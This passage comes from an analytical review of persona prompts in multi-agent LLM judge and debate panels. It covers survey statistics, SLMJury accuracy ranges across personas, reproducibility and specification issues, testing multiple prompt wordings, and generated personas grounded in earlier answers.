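|---|---|---|
| No persona specified | 81 | 53.6% |
| Written by hand before the debate | 43 | 28.5% |
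| Generated automatically for the task | 27 | 17.9% |

Designers wrote the personas by hand in about three-fifths of the approaches that specified any. This figure covers debate in general, and most of the studies concern problem-solving rather than text evaluation, so the share among debate evaluators may be quite different.

It is also unclear what counts as having a persona. According to the survey, 81 approaches give their agents distinct personas but only 70 specify personas at all, so at least 11 must count as having distinct personas but no specified ones. Motger and colleagues distinguish a persona from a functional role, such as judge or summarizer, and some systems may have been hard to classify. Only one researcher extracted the data from each paper, so the survey has no measure of how often two readers would have disagreed.

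One paper's main finding about personas is that studies rarely test their diversity as a separate variable. Researchers usually introduce different roles, stances or areas of expertise as part of a new system and then report how well the whole system performs. The results don't show which differences between the agents mattered, so another team doesn't know which parts of a persona it needs to keep.

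Motger and colleagues also found that papers often describe prompts, personas and model assignments incompletely. Of the 151 approaches, 66 (43.7%) ran only on closed models, which outsiders can use only through a provider. Publishing every prompt for those systems would not guarantee that anyone could repeat the run.

### Six persona prompts for the same judge

SLMJury measures how far a persona can shift a judge when everything else stays the same. Laddha and colleagues gave five small models six personas: Strict, Lenient, Industry, Logic, Safety and Helpfulness. Under each persona, each model judged 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect against a reference answer, once with an immediate verdict and once after reasoning at length. The range in the table is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst personas.

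| Judge | No persona, immediate | Range, immediate | No persona, with reasoning | Range, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8% | 10.49 | 83.7% | 6.15 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2% | 1.06 | 87.6% | 11.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 1.39 | 87.8% | 0.30 |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 0.55 | 87.2% | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 0.08 | 87.9% | 0.49 |

The effect of a persona depends heavily on the model and on whether the model reasons before answering. Phi-4-mini was fairly stable when it answered immediately, but when it reasoned first, the Strict persona cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%. Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a persona more opportunity to influence the verdict. That fits three of the five models, but for the other two, the range across personas narrowed with reasoning.

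The range also doesn't measure the effect of having any persona at all. All six personas improved the immediate verdicts of Qwen3-4B, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Strict raised its accuracy by 1.5 points and Lenient by 2.2, although the two call for opposite attitudes. The improvement probably came from something the prompts had in common, such as the extra text before the task. A study that tested only one of these personas could easily have attributed the improvement to that persona's character.

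The strongest judges' accuracy hardly changes between personas. For Qwen3-14B's immediate verdicts, the range is 0.08 points, or about 52 of the 64,824 answers. The verdicts themselves may still differ, because two personas could lead to errors on different answers. The judges may also have largely ignored the personas, which conflict with the task. The Logic persona's instruction is to judge "only based on internal reasoning quality", while the task prompt's instruction is to look only at the final answer. Several personas also mention partial credit or lower scores, which a right-or-wrong verdict can't express.

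Ignoring such instructions is desirable in a single judge, because its results then depend less on wording, but it would defeat the purpose of a persona panel. A panel's designer wants each persona to change the judgment, but wants two wordings of the same persona to give the same result. SLMJury tests only one wording per persona, so it can't separate the effect of a persona from the effect of its wording. Its results may also understate how sensitive judges are when they score open-ended text without a reference answer.

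### Publishing prompts and specifications

The simplest remedy is to publish everything needed to run the panel, including the full text of every prompt, the order of the agents, the exact model versions, the sampling settings, and the code that extracts scores from replies. Laddha and colleagues come close. They print their persona prompts exactly as used, list software versions, and run openly available models as judges on their own machines. Anyone who keeps a copy of those models can rerun them years later.

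Ma and colleagues released their code and fixed the random seeds, but they accessed three of their four main models through outside providers. Saving the agents' full replies would let other researchers check how the program read and combined the scores even if a provider withdrew a model.

Publishing personas in full makes it easier to repeat a run and reproduce its findings without guesswork. It doesn't help a designer decide which roles a panel should have, so other teams could copy a poorly chosen persona for years.

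Motger and colleagues propose a machine-readable specification that records a debate system as a set of standard fields. These would cover who takes part, who reads whose messages and when, and how the system reaches its result. Researchers could then compare two systems field by field, change one setting at a time, or search automatically for better settings. This would help because differences between published systems are often hard to find in the papers' prose.

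The survey's example specification of ChatEval shows how much this format can miss. The survey calls it a "near-constructive description" from which one could build the system, but the entry for personas reads only "Different personality traits through role prompts" and includes none of the prompt text. By the survey's definitions, ChatEval's Psychologist and Scientist have backgrounds, not personality traits, because their prompts describe expertise. A team working from this entry might write one stubborn agent and one agreeable agent and still match the specification.

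The example's version with a summarizer also contains an error. Its graph of who reads whom has nine arrows, six between the three debaters and three from the debaters to the summarizer. No arrow runs from the summarizer to the debaters, although ChatEval's debaters do read the summaries. A program that followed the graph would produce summaries but never deliver them. Still, a precise format makes such an error easy to find and correct. A specification would be much more useful if it included the full prompts, but the designer would still have to decide what they say.

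### Testing several wordings

A designer can also write several versions of each role and report how much the results vary. Suppose two wordings of a Critic reach correlations of 0.50 and 0.58 with human scores, and two wordings of a Teacher reach 0.55 and 0.57. The Teacher is ahead by 0.02 on average, but the two Critics differ by 0.08, so it would be unwise to conclude that teachers judge better than critics. Testing only the first wording of each role would have put the Teacher ahead by 0.05, while testing only the second would have put the Critic ahead by 0.01.

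Ideally, different people would write the versions from the same short brief, without seeing each other's work. The spread would then indicate how much another team's results might differ if it had only the description.

Using several prompt wordings can also improve the evaluator itself. In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 rate screenshots of web and app interfaces generated by 14 models, including itself. Averaging its ratings over five neutral wordings of the prompt, without personas or discussion, raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.716 to 0.789.

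Testing several versions of a role shows whether a result depends on one phrase, but the designer still has to choose which versions to write. Almost any result will look robust if the versions differ only in minor wording, and versions that give different instructions are effectively different roles. If the designer then picks the version that scores best on the test data, it may have scored best by chance.

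### Generated personas and personas with evidence

Generating personas automatically saves work when the task changes, but according to the survey, it also makes the debate depend on the generation step. With MAJ-Eval, for example, researchers choose the papers, model and prompt used to generate the personas instead of choosing the wording themselves.

Wu and colleagues also record what each persona has previously said. They created 1,000 personas with personality traits, ways of thinking, demographic details and levels of technical experience. Each persona answered questions about the study's five dimensions of interface quality, such as usability and the user's sense of control. When five of these personas later rate a screenshot, the prompt includes their earlier answers and an instruction to stay consistent with them. The idea is that a recorded opinion limits what the agent can plausibly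 say more than a label like "low agreeableness", which can justify almost any score.

The agents then read each other's ratings and may revise their own. The final score is a weighted average, in which a persona's weight is proportional to

1 + 0.5e + 0.5r

where e is its expertise and r is how well it represents the interface's likely users, both from 0 to 1. An expert and fully representative persona therefore has at most twice the weight of one that is neither.

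The tests covered 7,000 screenshots, each rated by five people on a five-point scale. Removing the method's components one after another gave the results below, shown with the neutral wordings for comparison:

| Evaluator | Pearson correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one prompt | 0.716 | 0.435 |
| Five neutral wordings, averaged | 0.789 | 0.277 |
| Five personas without earlier answers | 0.811 | 0.196 |
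| Five personas with earlier answers | 0.891 | 0.121 |
| Full method, with discussion and weighting | 0.922 | 0.110 |

Personas without earlier answers had a correlation only 0.022 higher than neutral wordings, though their average error was clearly lower. Adding the earlier answers raised the correlation by another 0.080, and discussion and weighting together added 0.031. This is encouraging evidence for giving personas more than a list of traits. But the answers also add concrete detail about what users might want from an interface, and the study did not test whether a neutral judge would improve if given the same detail.

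The term "evidence" can also mislead here, because a language model wrote the earlier answers in character. These answers make a persona's opinions more consistent, but they do not show that any real user holds them. For example, Wu and colleagues report that personas with high and low technical skill ranked the 14 interface-generating models less similarly on control (a correlation of 0.70) than overall (0.85). They did not check whether real users at those skill levels differ in the same way.

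Interviews, surveys or past ratings from real users would be a firmer basis for a persona. Researchers could also use them to check whether a persona misrepresents its group. They would still have to decide whom to recruit, which questions to ask and how much weight to give each group. Transferring personas to a new task would also still take a lot of work, since answers about a user's control over an interface are little help in deciding what a patient needs from a medical summary.

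### The case for writing roles by hand

Every remedy leaves some choices to the researcher, but hand-written roles make those choices easy to inspect. ChatEval's five personas total about 210 words, so anyone can read them in a minute and notice that the General Public persona is described as following an investigation unrelated to the task. Finding a similar flaw among 1,000 generated personas, each with its own set of answers, would take far longer.

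A designer can also fit a hand-written role closely to its purpose. Motger and colleagues say that manual assignment gives precise control over the panel but requires assuming in advance which perspectives matter. That assumption is reasonable for many users. For example, a hospital that checks its own patient leaflets may know from past complaints that wrong doses and difficult vocabulary cause most of the problems, so it can write one role for each. The hospital doesn't need those roles to work on other texts, such as children's stories.

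Hand-written roles are probably easiest to reproduce when they describe a check instead of a character. "Flag every dose that does not appear in the source" leaves less room for interpretation than "You are a careful nurse", and two teams are more likely to write it in similar words. Shared definitions such as MQM's error types have the same advantage. Checks work less well for qualities like how warm or interesting a text is, which are hard to reduce to a checklist.

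Reading a role shows only what the designer asked for, but the model may do something else. Nobody could have predicted from the prompts in SLMJury that the Strict and Lenient roles would both make Qwen3-4B more accurate. The hospital would still need to test its roles on leaflets that its own staff have already checked.
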